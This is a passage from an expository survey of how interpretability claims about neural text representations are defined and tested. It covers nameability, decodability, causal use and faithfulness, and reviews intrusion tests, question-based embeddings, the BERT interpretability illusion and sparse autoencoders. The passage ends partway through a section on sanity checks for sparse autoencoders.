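# Evaluating interpretability claims for neural text representations

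## What it means to call a text representation interpretable

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a machine learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. For models that work with text, much of this research concerns vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A neural language model turns every piece of text into vectors, then does arithmetic on them to perform tasks such as sorting film reviews or continuing a paragraph. Training sets these numbers without anyone assigning them a meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a vector represents.

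Researchers often call a text vector, or part of one, interpretable, but they may mean different things. One may mean that people can name what a single number in the vector represents. Another may mean that a small classifier can recover the sentence's grammar from the vector, or that an explanation of a prediction matches what the model computed. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. The confusion is more harmful when someone infers interpretability from a different merit of a model, such as stability. A model whose output barely changes when its input changes slightly is in one sense better behaved, but it is not necessarily easier to understand.

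### From a sentence to its vectors

To process the sentence "The bank approved my loan," a language system first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per token. Word2vec, an influential early method, fills such a table by training a small model to predict which words occur near a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "loan" should be close to the one for "mortgage". A representation is any vector that a model uses to stand for a word, a sentence or a position in a text, and each number in the vector is a dimension.

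A lookup table gives "bank" the same vector whether the sentence concerns a lender or a river. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, get round this by computing a new vector for every position at every layer. These inner vectors are the model's hidden states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write one layer as two additions, omitting the normalisation steps:

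$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ stands for the input vectors and $h_\ell$ for the hidden states after layer $\ell$. The attention step, Attn, carries information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions open to it and adds in a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions. The MLP step, a small neural network, then transforms each position separately. BERT processes text in both directions at once, so "approved" and "loan" can push the vector at "bank" towards the lending sense. In a model that runs from left to right, the position of "bank" receives information only from "The" and from itself, so evidence from "loan" can enter only at positions after "bank". In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) studied versions of BERT and its variant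 RoBERTa whose hidden states each have 768 dimensions. To get one vector for a whole text, they averaged the hidden states of the second-last layer over all positions.

The individual dimensions of this running sum have no special status, unlike those inside the MLP step, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Later components read a hidden state $h$ by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. If we rotate every hidden state by a matrix $R$ and undo the rotation inside every $W$, the result is the same, because $(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh$. As long as we also apply the rotation to the components that write into the sum, the model's outputs do not change, even though each dimension is now a blend of the old ones. Researchers therefore look beyond single dimensions for features, which are directions in a representation, or units of a sparse autoencoder, that they take to represent one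 thing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few active features from a large learned set.

One more tool recurs throughout the subject, the gradient. Suppose a classifier that works on these vectors gives the example sentence a score of 0.90 for the topic "finance". Raise one number in the input vector of "loan" by 0.01, and the score goes up to 0.902. The derivative of the score with respect to that number is then about 0.2, the change in output per unit of change in input. The gradient is the list of such derivatives, one for each input number. For a small nudge $\delta$ to the input $x$,

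$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta,$$

so if the gradient is short, no small nudge moves the score much. The approximation holds only close to $x$, and this is awkward for text. One can add 0.01 to a coordinate of "loan", but there is generally no word at the new spot. Replacing "loan" with "mortgage" is a jump, and the gradient at "loan" may predict its effect badly.

### One word, four claims

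In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature pointed to the latter. Some researchers wanted grounds for trusting a model, while others wanted hints about causes in the world or a check on fairness, and these aims have different requirements.

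Authors differed just as much in which properties they called interpretability. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model but may not show how it works. A model might be called transparent because a person can step through the whole computation in reasonable time, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because the training procedure comes with guarantees. A linear model, the usual example of an interpretable model, can meet the third criterion but fail the first two if it has thousands of heavily engineered inputs, because nobody can follow the sum or say what its terms mean. Listing the nearest neighbours of a word2vec vector, as word2vec's creators did to see what the model had learned, is post-hoc explanation by example. Lipton concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable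 should give a specific definition and evidence that the model meets it.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, still found considerable confusion about the notion of interpretability, and proposed judging interpretations by their predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance to a human audience. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reported that the language-processing community had no established technical definition of it. They attributed this to the usual phrasing, which says that a model is explainable if people can understand its internal mechanics. "People" may mean developers or end users, and "mechanics" may mean what knowledge the model encodes or why it makes a given prediction.

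Applied to text representations, the word covers at least four claims:

- Nameability is the degree to which people, or a language model in their place, can say what a dimension or feature responds to.
- Decodability is the degree to which someone can predict a property of the text from its representation. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property while the representation stays frozen.
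- Causal use means that the model's behaviour depends on the property as the representation encodes it. Testing this takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the representation.
- Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. For a single prediction the explanation often consists of word-importance scores, one number per input word for its contribution.

The table applies each claim to the example sentence and a classifier that labels its topic "finance". Since Lipton wrote, researchers have increasingly demanded that interpretability claims be testable, and the last column addresses that demand. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) moved the discussion from definitions to research practice, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims must be falsifiable,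 reproducible and predictive. Several cells mention a null comparison, which repeats the same test where there should be nothing to find, such as on an untrained network or with random labels.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameability | "Dimension 212 responds to words about money." | People who know only the label can pick out new words that score high on the dimension. | The label picks out new high-scoring words no better than a label borrowed from another dimension. |
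| Decodability | "The vector at 'bank' reveals whether the word means a lender or a riverside." | A simple probe predicts the sense in unseen sentences and clearly beats its null comparison. | The probe does no better than chance, or no better than its null comparison. This counts only against probes of the kind tried. |
| Causal use | "The classifier relies on the encoded lending sense to output 'finance'." | Changing the encoded sense, and little else, changes the label in the predicted way; random changes of equal size do not. | Removing the sense wherever the model encodes it affects the label no more than removing a random direction. |
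| Faithfulness | "The classifier output 'finance' mainly because of 'loan'." | The importance scores agree with the measured effect of changing each word, on wrong predictions as well as right ones. | Replacing "loan" leaves the output as it was, while replacing a word with a low score reverses it. |

In practice, one of these claims can be true when another is false. A translation model may encode the syntactic tree of a sentence without using it to translate. Lyu and colleagues make the general point that "what is known" does not imply "what is used", and cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic features that were irrelevant to the task. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may compute with units of information for which people have no word, so a direction can matter to the output even if nobody can name it. Even a well-chosen name is little evidence that the model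 uses the feature it describes, because that feature may merely accompany whatever the model does use.

### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human understands. They complained that existing evaluations largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the possible tests into three levels.

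The most demanding level of evaluation tests explanations on the real task with its real users. For instance, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors than they do with explanations written by people. For a text classifier, the users would be moderators or complaint handlers doing their ordinary work.

A less expensive level of evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. In word intrusion, one such test, participants look for the word that does not belong in a group.

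The least demanding level of evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy, such as the sparsity of a model, and reports that it improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim require that earlier experiments with people have already shown that the proxy goes with understanding. Anyone who offers a small gradient as evidence of interpretability is using a proxy. Gradient penalties, which are training terms that penalize large derivatives, make the gradient smaller by design, but experiments with people are still needed to show that a smaller gradient goes with understanding.

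Human judgement is the right way to assess nameability but can be the wrong way to assess faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible ones, but nothing in its training ties them to the model whose decision it is supposed to explain. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but false account of how the model arrived at it.

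An explanation can be useful without being even roughly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents which words mattered. The system would also pass a test in which people predict the model's output, at least in a task with two possible answers, because someone who can work out the right answer would pick the other one whenever punctuation is highlighted. The upper levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme are therefore strong tests of usefulness but cannot establish faithfulness.

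Jacovi and Goldberg argued that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human ratings of explanations nor human-provided correct answers, since an explanation of a wrong prediction has to be as accurate as any other. They also held that a model its designers call inherently interpretable has to pass the same tests as other models. But they thought it too crude to judge explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They called instead for degrees of faithfulness, assessed for a particular model and task or for a region of similar inputs, and left how to measure those degrees as an open problem.

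### Current usage

The vocabulary has since become more exact, though not uniform. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for the whole effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. They reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines a model's internals and also intervenes on them to support causal claims. Even an accurate probe does not meet that standard on its own, because it shows only that the information is present in the representation.

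They also define a feature strictly, as a structure in the space of hidden states whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Elsewhere they add that humans should be able to interpret the concept. Saying that a model has a feature for money in this sense therefore means claiming decodability, causal use and probably nameability. Everyday usage is looser. The same survey describes many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract as possibly non-causal or illusory, and any that are would not count as features under the strict definition. Readers therefore need to check which tests support a paper's use of the word.

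For evaluation, Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's notion: it asks whether the importance scores given to a model's components match the effects of intervening on them. Causal validity asks whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific to a behaviour. Human interpretability has a measure in the spirit of Doshi-Velez and Kim, the gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model when they have the explanation:

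$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The remaining criteria are completeness, which is the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for, and stability, which is whether a finding holds under a new random seed, different settings or a paraphrase of the input.

### Why robustness is a different kind of property

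Stability in that sense is a property of findings about a model, whereas robustness is the stability of the model's predictions when the input changes in a stated way, such as masking, word substitution or a move to a new domain. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "robustness" is also used for some tests of explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one family of tests that counts an explanation method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Passing such a test is sometimes called "interpretability robustness". They add that these tests are hard to apply to text because its inputs are discrete. Doshi-Velez and Kim keep the two properties separate, listing robustness with fairness and privacy as something an explanation might help people check.

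Researchers measure robustness by running the model on original and altered inputs and comparing the outputs, without having to examine its internals. Even the gradient of the output with respect to the input depends only on the function the model computes, and two networks with different internals can compute the same function. The rotation described earlier, for example, changes no predictions, so robustness stays the same on every test, but it turns a dimension that once responded to money into a mixture that no one can name. Similarly, suppose we append to each hidden state a number that records whether the sentence contains a plural noun, and give that number zero weight in all later computation. A probe can then read the property directly, even if it could not before, but the model's robustness does not change.

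A similar argument applies to causal use and faithfulness. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input-output behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. An account that is true of one would be false of the other. Some tests of faithfulness assume the contrary, that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption but did not defend it. One could reconcile it with the rotation example by saying that rotated vectors carry the same reasoning in another form, but it is much harder to reconcile with two models that behave identically when only one relies on shortcuts. Training for robustness may still tend to produce more interpretable representations, but a robustness score cannot establish that it does.

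Treating robustness and interpretability as one quantity can reverse a comparison between models. Crothers and colleagues examined a common faithfulness score, which is calculated by masking a text's most important words one after another and is higher when the model's prediction changes early. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, BERT and RoBERTa classified about equally well, yet BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8. RoBERTa's prediction never changed during masking on 86% of the texts, against 9% for BERT. Roughly nine in ten of the comments were inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment seldom makes it toxic, so keeping the same prediction was arguably correct. An earlier comparison had suggested, based on RoBERTa's lower scores, that it might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues concluded that such scores can be used to rank explanation methods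 on one model but should not be used to rank models by interpretability.

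## Whether people can name the dimensions of a text vector

Evidence that people can name a dimension has to come from a test they can fail. If a researcher shows someone the top words of a dimension and asks what they have in common, the person will usually give an answer. The word intrusion test avoids this problem by using a question with a correct answer.

### Finding the intruder

To test the claim that dimension 212 responds to words about money, a researcher ranks the whole vocabulary by its value on that dimension and takes the four highest words, perhaps "loan", "mortgage", "credit" and "bank". She adds an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking, such as "violin", shuffles the five words and asks people which one does not belong. "Violin" stands out if the top words share a theme; otherwise people have to guess, and they will be right one time in five. The intruder must also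 rank high on some other dimension, so that people don't spot it merely because it is obscure.

Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced the test for topic models, which describe a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a set of probabilities over words. Practitioners typically assumed that the topics were meaningful. According to a slide summary by Mayhew (2013), crowd workers judged three kinds of topic model, and the original test combined a topic's five most probable words with one intruder, so a random guess was right one time in six. Chang and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting unseen text could have less meaningful topics, so a model's performance cannot establish whether people can name its topics.

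The scores need some statistics before they mean much. Suppose people find the intruder on 60 of 100 dimensions, with five words per question. The 95% interval is

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.10,$$

so the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%, far above the 20% that guessing would give. Comparisons between two sets of vectors are harder. If both score around 60% on 100 dimensions each, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. A score of 60% also does not mean that 60% of the dimensions are coherent. If people always succeed on coherent dimensions and guess on the others, a share $p$ of coherent dimensions produces a score of $p + 0.2(1-p)$, and 60% corresponds to $p = 0.5$.

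### Dense and sparse word vectors

In word2vec and the similar GloVe vectors, nearly every word has a nonzero value on each of 300 dimensions. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) tried to make dimensions easier to name by factorising a table of word co-occurrences while requiring most values to be zero and none to be negative. Such constraints are based partly on studies in which people list the properties of things. Someone describing Pittsburgh mentions its bridges and its weather, but not that it lacks a Statue of Liberty.

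Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, started from finished GloVe and word2vec vectors and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each one as 1,000 values between 0 and 1. Its training loss adds two penalties to the error in reconstructing the original vector. One applies when a dimension's average value over the vocabulary exceeds a target, which they set at 0.15. A dimension could still meet that target by being slightly active for every word, so the other penalty pushes each value $z_h(x)$ towards 0 or 1:

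$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_h z_h(x)\,\bigl(1 - z_h(x)\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the set of words and $h$ runs over the dimensions. A dimension with the value 0.5 on four words has the same average as one with the values 1, 1, 0 and 0. The formula charges the first 0.25 per word and the second nothing.

They then ran an intrusion test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, covering 300 dimensions from each set of vectors. Each question mixed a dimension's four top words with an intruder chosen by Murphy's rule. Three workers answered every question, and the majority answer counted. For comparison, they included vectors made by the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues (2015), which rewrites each word vector as a non-negative sum of a few learned basis vectors.

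| Vectors | Intruder found (GloVe) | All three workers agree (GloVe) | Intruder found (word2vec) | All three workers agree (word2vec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, dense | 23% | 22% | 26% | 18% |
| Sparse coding | 28% | 21% | 42% | 28% |
| SPINE | 68% | 47% | 75% | 48% |

With 300 questions, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the result for the original GloVe vectors is indistinguishable from guessing. This is unsurprising given the word lists. The top words for one of the strongest GloVe dimensions for "mathematics" were "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses", while those for a SPINE dimension for the same word were "theorem", "mathematical", "mathematician" and "equations".

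Three annotators guessing at random would all pick the same word only 4% of the time. On the original GloVe vectors, they did so 22% of the time, even though they hardly ever beat chance at finding the intruder. They evidently agreed on which word seemed out of place, but were usually wrong. Agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that a dimension has a meaning, unless someone also checks their answers against the ranking.

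Sparsity alone does not explain SPINE's lead, since the sparse coding vectors built on GloVe barely improved on the dense ones. Part of the lead may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of topic coherence that is known to track human judgements. For sparse coding, they used the settings its developers recommended, which were chosen for performance on word similarity.

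SPINE's vectors did better than the originals on some tasks and worse on others. Question classification accuracy rose from 82.8% to 88.2% with GloVe and from 88.4% to 92.4% with word2vec. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell in both cases, from 68.4 to 62.8 for word2vec. The comparison slightly favors SPINE, because its vectors give a classifier 1,000 inputs while the originals give it 300. With 2,000 or more dimensions, intrusion scores improved further but performance on the tasks dropped severely. Subramanian and colleagues describe the extreme case, a vector with one dimension for each vocabulary word. Anybody can name its dimensions, but it performs much worse because it does not record that "loan" and "mortgage" are related.

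### Replacing the participants

Since crowd workers are slow and cost money, researchers look for automatic substitutes. Most rest on the idea that items which belong together should lie close together in some other vector space. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, give a version for whole text excerpts. Take $N$ excerpts that activate a feature, with sentence vectors $e_i^+$, and $N$ that do not, with vectors $e_i^-$. For one more activating excerpt $q^+$, calculate

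$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right).$$

If an extra excerpt that activates the feature has cosines of 0.7 and 0.6 with its own group and 0.3 and 0.2 with the other, $\Delta_+$ is 0.4. The same calculation for an extra excerpt that does not activate the feature gives a second quantity, and together the two measure how well the groups separate.

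Paulo and Belrose compared the similarity score with people's accuracy at finding an intruding excerpt, and found a correlation of 0.48 across 56 sparse autoencoder features. When the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the intruder test, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 on a smaller set. A capable language model is thus a reasonable stand-in for a person for ranking features, while the similarity formula accounts for less than a quarter of the variance in human scores. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the formula's poor sensitivity to which word in the excerpt activated the feature. However, the human judges were the researchers themselves, and the figures may not hold for the dimensions of word vectors.

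### Dimensions that are questions

Researchers can also choose the names in advance instead of discovering them. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) build a sentence vector, or embedding, by asking a large language model (LLM) a list of yes/no questions about the sentence. If the first question is "Does the input mention time?", the first dimension is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their method, QA-Emb, does not involve training the LLM, but it requires good questions. They prompted GPT-4 to write the questions, then dropped those that did not help with the task.

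The main task was to predict fMRI recordings of brain activity in three people listening to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. QA-Emb's predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.116 on average. That was 26% better than an established set of 985 interpretable word features and 5% better than BERT, but 7% worse than the best of the LLaMA language models. For one listener, 29 questions were enough to outperform all 985 word features. QA-Emb did less well on a simplified search task, where its mean reciprocal rank with 2,000 questions was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25, an old method that matches words. A score of 1 would mean that the right document always came first.

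Every new question means another call to the language model for every text. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, estimated that answering 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million passages of the MS MARCO search collection would cost about $245,000 with GPT-4o-mini. Their own system, CQG-MBQA, brought this down to $41. It also writes its questions in a more systematic way:

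1. Group 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters of similar texts.
2. For each cluster, show a language model six texts from inside it and 36 from outside, half of them from neighbouring clusters, and request questions whose answer is yes for the first group only.
3. Try each question on new texts and score it by the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside.
4. Keep up to four of the best questions per cluster and discard near-duplicates. This left 9,614 questions.

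The saving comes from using small classifiers to predict the language model's answers. A frozen text encoder called AnglE turns the text into an ordinary dense vector, and each question has its own classifier that takes this vector as input. CQG-MBQA is therefore a set of 9,614 probes, in the sense used in the previous section. Because AnglE supplies all the information, comparing it with CQG-MBQA gives a fairly clean measure of how much is lost by forcing a representation through named yes/no dimensions.

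| Task (average over seven datasets) | AnglE, dense | CQG-MBQA | Best other interpretable method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (rank correlation × 100) | 85.9 | 77.6 | 65.2 (QA-Emb's style of question) |
| Retrieval (nDCG@10) | 60.0 | 30.3 | 48.0 (BM25) |
| Clustering (V-measure) | 42.1 | 35.5 | 29.0 (QA-Emb's style of question) |

The loss is moderate for similarity and clustering, but the retrieval score falls by half. Finding the one passage that answers a query probably depends on details, such as a particular name or number, that few of the questions cover.

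Naming by construction guarantees that each dimension comes with a statement of what it should record, which anyone can check for a given text by reading it. The whole vector may still be unreadable, because a person might have to read hundreds of questions to learn why two sentences count as similar. Sun and colleagues define the "cognitive load" of a comparison as the number of questions answered yes for both texts. For pairs of sentences, the average was 449, and it rose to 1,467 with QA-Emb's style of question.

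Later work tries to shorten the list. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly splits each cluster into smaller ones and writes questions at every level, from 861 broad questions at the second level to 13,914 specific ones at the fourth. The system computes similarity with the specific questions but shows the reader the broad ones that summarise them. This leaves less to read, and performance stays the same because the vectors have not changed. But the reader no longer sees exactly what the system compared. A broad question is a safe summary only if a yes to the specific question implies a yes to the broad one, and at many pairs of levels an automatic check found this for just over two thirds of the questions. In the paper's own example, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" is replaced by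 "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", but a text can be educational without discussing either kind of concept.

Other recent designs don't use yes/no answers. Wang and colleagues (2025) define each dimension as a text's similarity to a fixed anchor text. Oda and colleagues object that these vectors are dense, so different readers may interpret them differently. But Oda and colleagues' evidence about readers is also thin. They measure cognitive load by counting questions, and they acknowledge that people need to evaluate the questions more fully. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, this count is still a proxy that no experiment has yet linked to understanding.

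### When the answers are wrong

A dimension with a clear name can hold the wrong value. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 yes/no classification datasets. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance on the question "Is the input about math research?" The negative examples came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes to most of them. A dimension built on that question would record something like whether the text looks quantitative. Its name would mislead readers more than having no name would, because it gives them no reason to look further.

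The classifiers in CQG-MBQA are a second source of error. They reproduce the language model's answers with 96% accuracy, but always answering no would score 88%, because 88% of the answers are no. Of the classifiers' yes answers, only 74% matched the language model's. CQG-MBQA explains the similarity of two texts only by listing questions that the classifiers answered yes for both. If errors on the two texts were independent, the language model would also answer yes for both on only about 55% of the listed questions ($0.74^2$).

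The true figure may be lower, because half the texts in the training and test data came from the cluster for which the question was written, making yes a much more common answer than it would be in an arbitrary collection. The classifiers gave a false yes for about 4% of the texts whose correct answer was no. If the correct answer were yes for only 2% of texts, the same error rates would make roughly two in three yes answers false. Raising the threshold for a yes reduces the number of false ones and shortens the list to read, but past a certain point it worsens performance. Oda and colleagues found that performance on all three tasks peaked at a permissive threshold of around 0.3, and warned that a very low threshold would produce yes answers that people would disagree with.

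Task performance is a poor way to detect such errors. Benara and colleagues also trained a small model to reproduce all 674 answers in one pass. It disagreed with the original on 11.5% of them, yet the correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. They explain that each prediction draws on many questions and many stretches of text, so individual errors average out. This helps prediction but does not make any single entry more reliable. The remedy is to have people answer a sample of the questions and to report precision on yes answers separately for each dimension.

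### A direction that changes its meaning

So far the inputs have been either a fixed vocabulary, which a researcher can read in full, or questions with names supplied in advance. With a language model's hidden states, a researcher can read only a sample of the texts that might activate a dimension. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that such a sample can badly mislead. They collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets and took BERT's final-layer vector for the token it adds to the front of every text. For each dimension, they then read the ten sentences with the highest values.

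The top sentences for dimension 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets, and someone who saw only one of the datasets would have labeled the dimension confidently. In questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

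To see how common this was, they had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a single dimension | 25 | 80% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real in that random sentences seldom showed any. But random directions showed patterns as often as BERT's own dimensions did, so finding a pattern in a dimension is no reason to think that dimension is special. The patterns also did not carry over between datasets. A single dimension had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

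Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, distinct enough that a linear classifier can tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together within a region. The sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, and therefore alike, whatever the direction encodes. Third, the annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns.

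Some directions did have a more stable meaning. One test paired each dimension with common words and measured whether each word became steadily more or less frequent as the value on the dimension rose. Within one dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance in all four. So most, but not all, of the regularities found in one dataset are specific to it.

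They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. Pooling the corpora and taking the ten highest sentences overall would often hide differences between the datasets. For 62% of the dataset pairs they examined, every top-ten sentence from one dataset outranked every top-ten sentence from the other, so the pooled top ten would all come from one dataset. Drawing the top sentences from each corpus separately avoids this. A better test is to write the label on one corpus and have people use it to predict high and low scores on another.

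This procedure exposes labels that depend on a single corpus. It cannot cover kinds of text that nobody sampled, and it helps little when a direction mixes many concepts. If a direction combines ten concepts, its top ten sentences may contain one example of each, and annotators will see no pattern even though the model encodes all ten. To catch annotators who see patterns too readily, the test also needs sets of random sentences that they cannot tell apart from the real sets. It should include random directions too, at least when the claim is that a model's own dimensions are unusually meaningful.

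### From a name to the computation

How much a name explains depends on where the named dimension sits in the computation. The fMRI model is the most favourable case because it is a linear regression, which multiplies each yes by a weight and adds up the results. With 29 questions, a person can read all of it. Benara and colleagues mapped these weights across the brain, and the question about descriptions of a physical setting had high weights in regions that neuroscientists already associate with places. The names help explain how the regression gets from answers to predictions, but not how the language model decided that a sentence describes a physical setting.

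CQG-MBQA leaves more unexplained. When it scores two texts as similar, a reader can list the shared answers behind the score, but a classifier computes each answer from AnglE's dense vector, whose dimensions are still as hard to name. The list also does not explain why AnglE places the two texts close together, because AnglE does not compute similarity from these answers. SPINE has a similar limitation, since its names apply to a classifier trained on SPINE's vectors but not to an existing classifier that runs on the original word2vec vectors.

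A label for a direction inside BERT supports the fewest conclusions. Even if the label fits every corpus tried, it describes only which texts produce high values along that direction, not whether later layers use those values. The label is still useful as a hypothesis, because researchers can use it to decide what to change in the representation and to predict which outputs will change as a result.

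## Whether features found by sparse autoencoders mean what their labels say

Annotators saw patterns in random directions of BERT as often as in BERT's own dimensions, so labeling the inside of a language model first requires a way to choose directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) choose directions, called features, so that each hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. One SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another grade them. A good grade shows that the label helps predict when the feature is active, at least on the tested passages. It is weaker evidence that the label is exact, and even weaker evidence that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

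### From a hidden state to a list of features

The usual explanation for why a single dimension responds to unrelated things is superposition, meaning that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a hidden state with two dimensions represents three topics, each with its own direction: money (1, 0), music (−0.5, 0.87) and rivers (−0.5, −0.87). A text about money might have the hidden state (2, 0), and one about music (−1, 1.73). All three topics change the value of the first dimension, and both music and rivers change the second, so no single-topic label fits either dimension.

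We can still recover the topic if only one is active at a time. The products of (2, 0) with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves the money feature with a value of 2, and multiplying its direction by 2 gives back the hidden state. An SAE follows the same procedure, except that training has to find the directions. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

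The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ produces one number per feature, and the sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, by the feature's value and adds up the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right],$$

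where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature values times a constant. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, turned 2,304 dimensions into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 of them active at a time.

Many newer SAEs drop the L1 penalty and use the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives both approaches from the same optimisation problem. For one feature with encoder output $u$, the best non-negative value $v$ under an L1 penalty minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-u)^2+\lambda v$, which gives $v=\max(u-\lambda,0)$. With $u=3$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the value is 2.5, so the penalty shrinks strong features as well as removing weak ones. TopK keeps the 3 unchanged if it is among the $k$ largest outputs. Another common rule, JumpReLU,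 keeps every output above a threshold unchanged.

None of these rules allows negative values, so a direction that runs from "man" to "woman" needs two features, one for each end, and neither label mentions the contrast. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose keeping the outputs with the largest absolute values. In their example, a single feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

An SAE that reconstructs hidden states well may still have found the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, built each data point from about 20 of them, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features each. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 if the SAE always outputs the average data point and 1 if it reproduces every point exactly.

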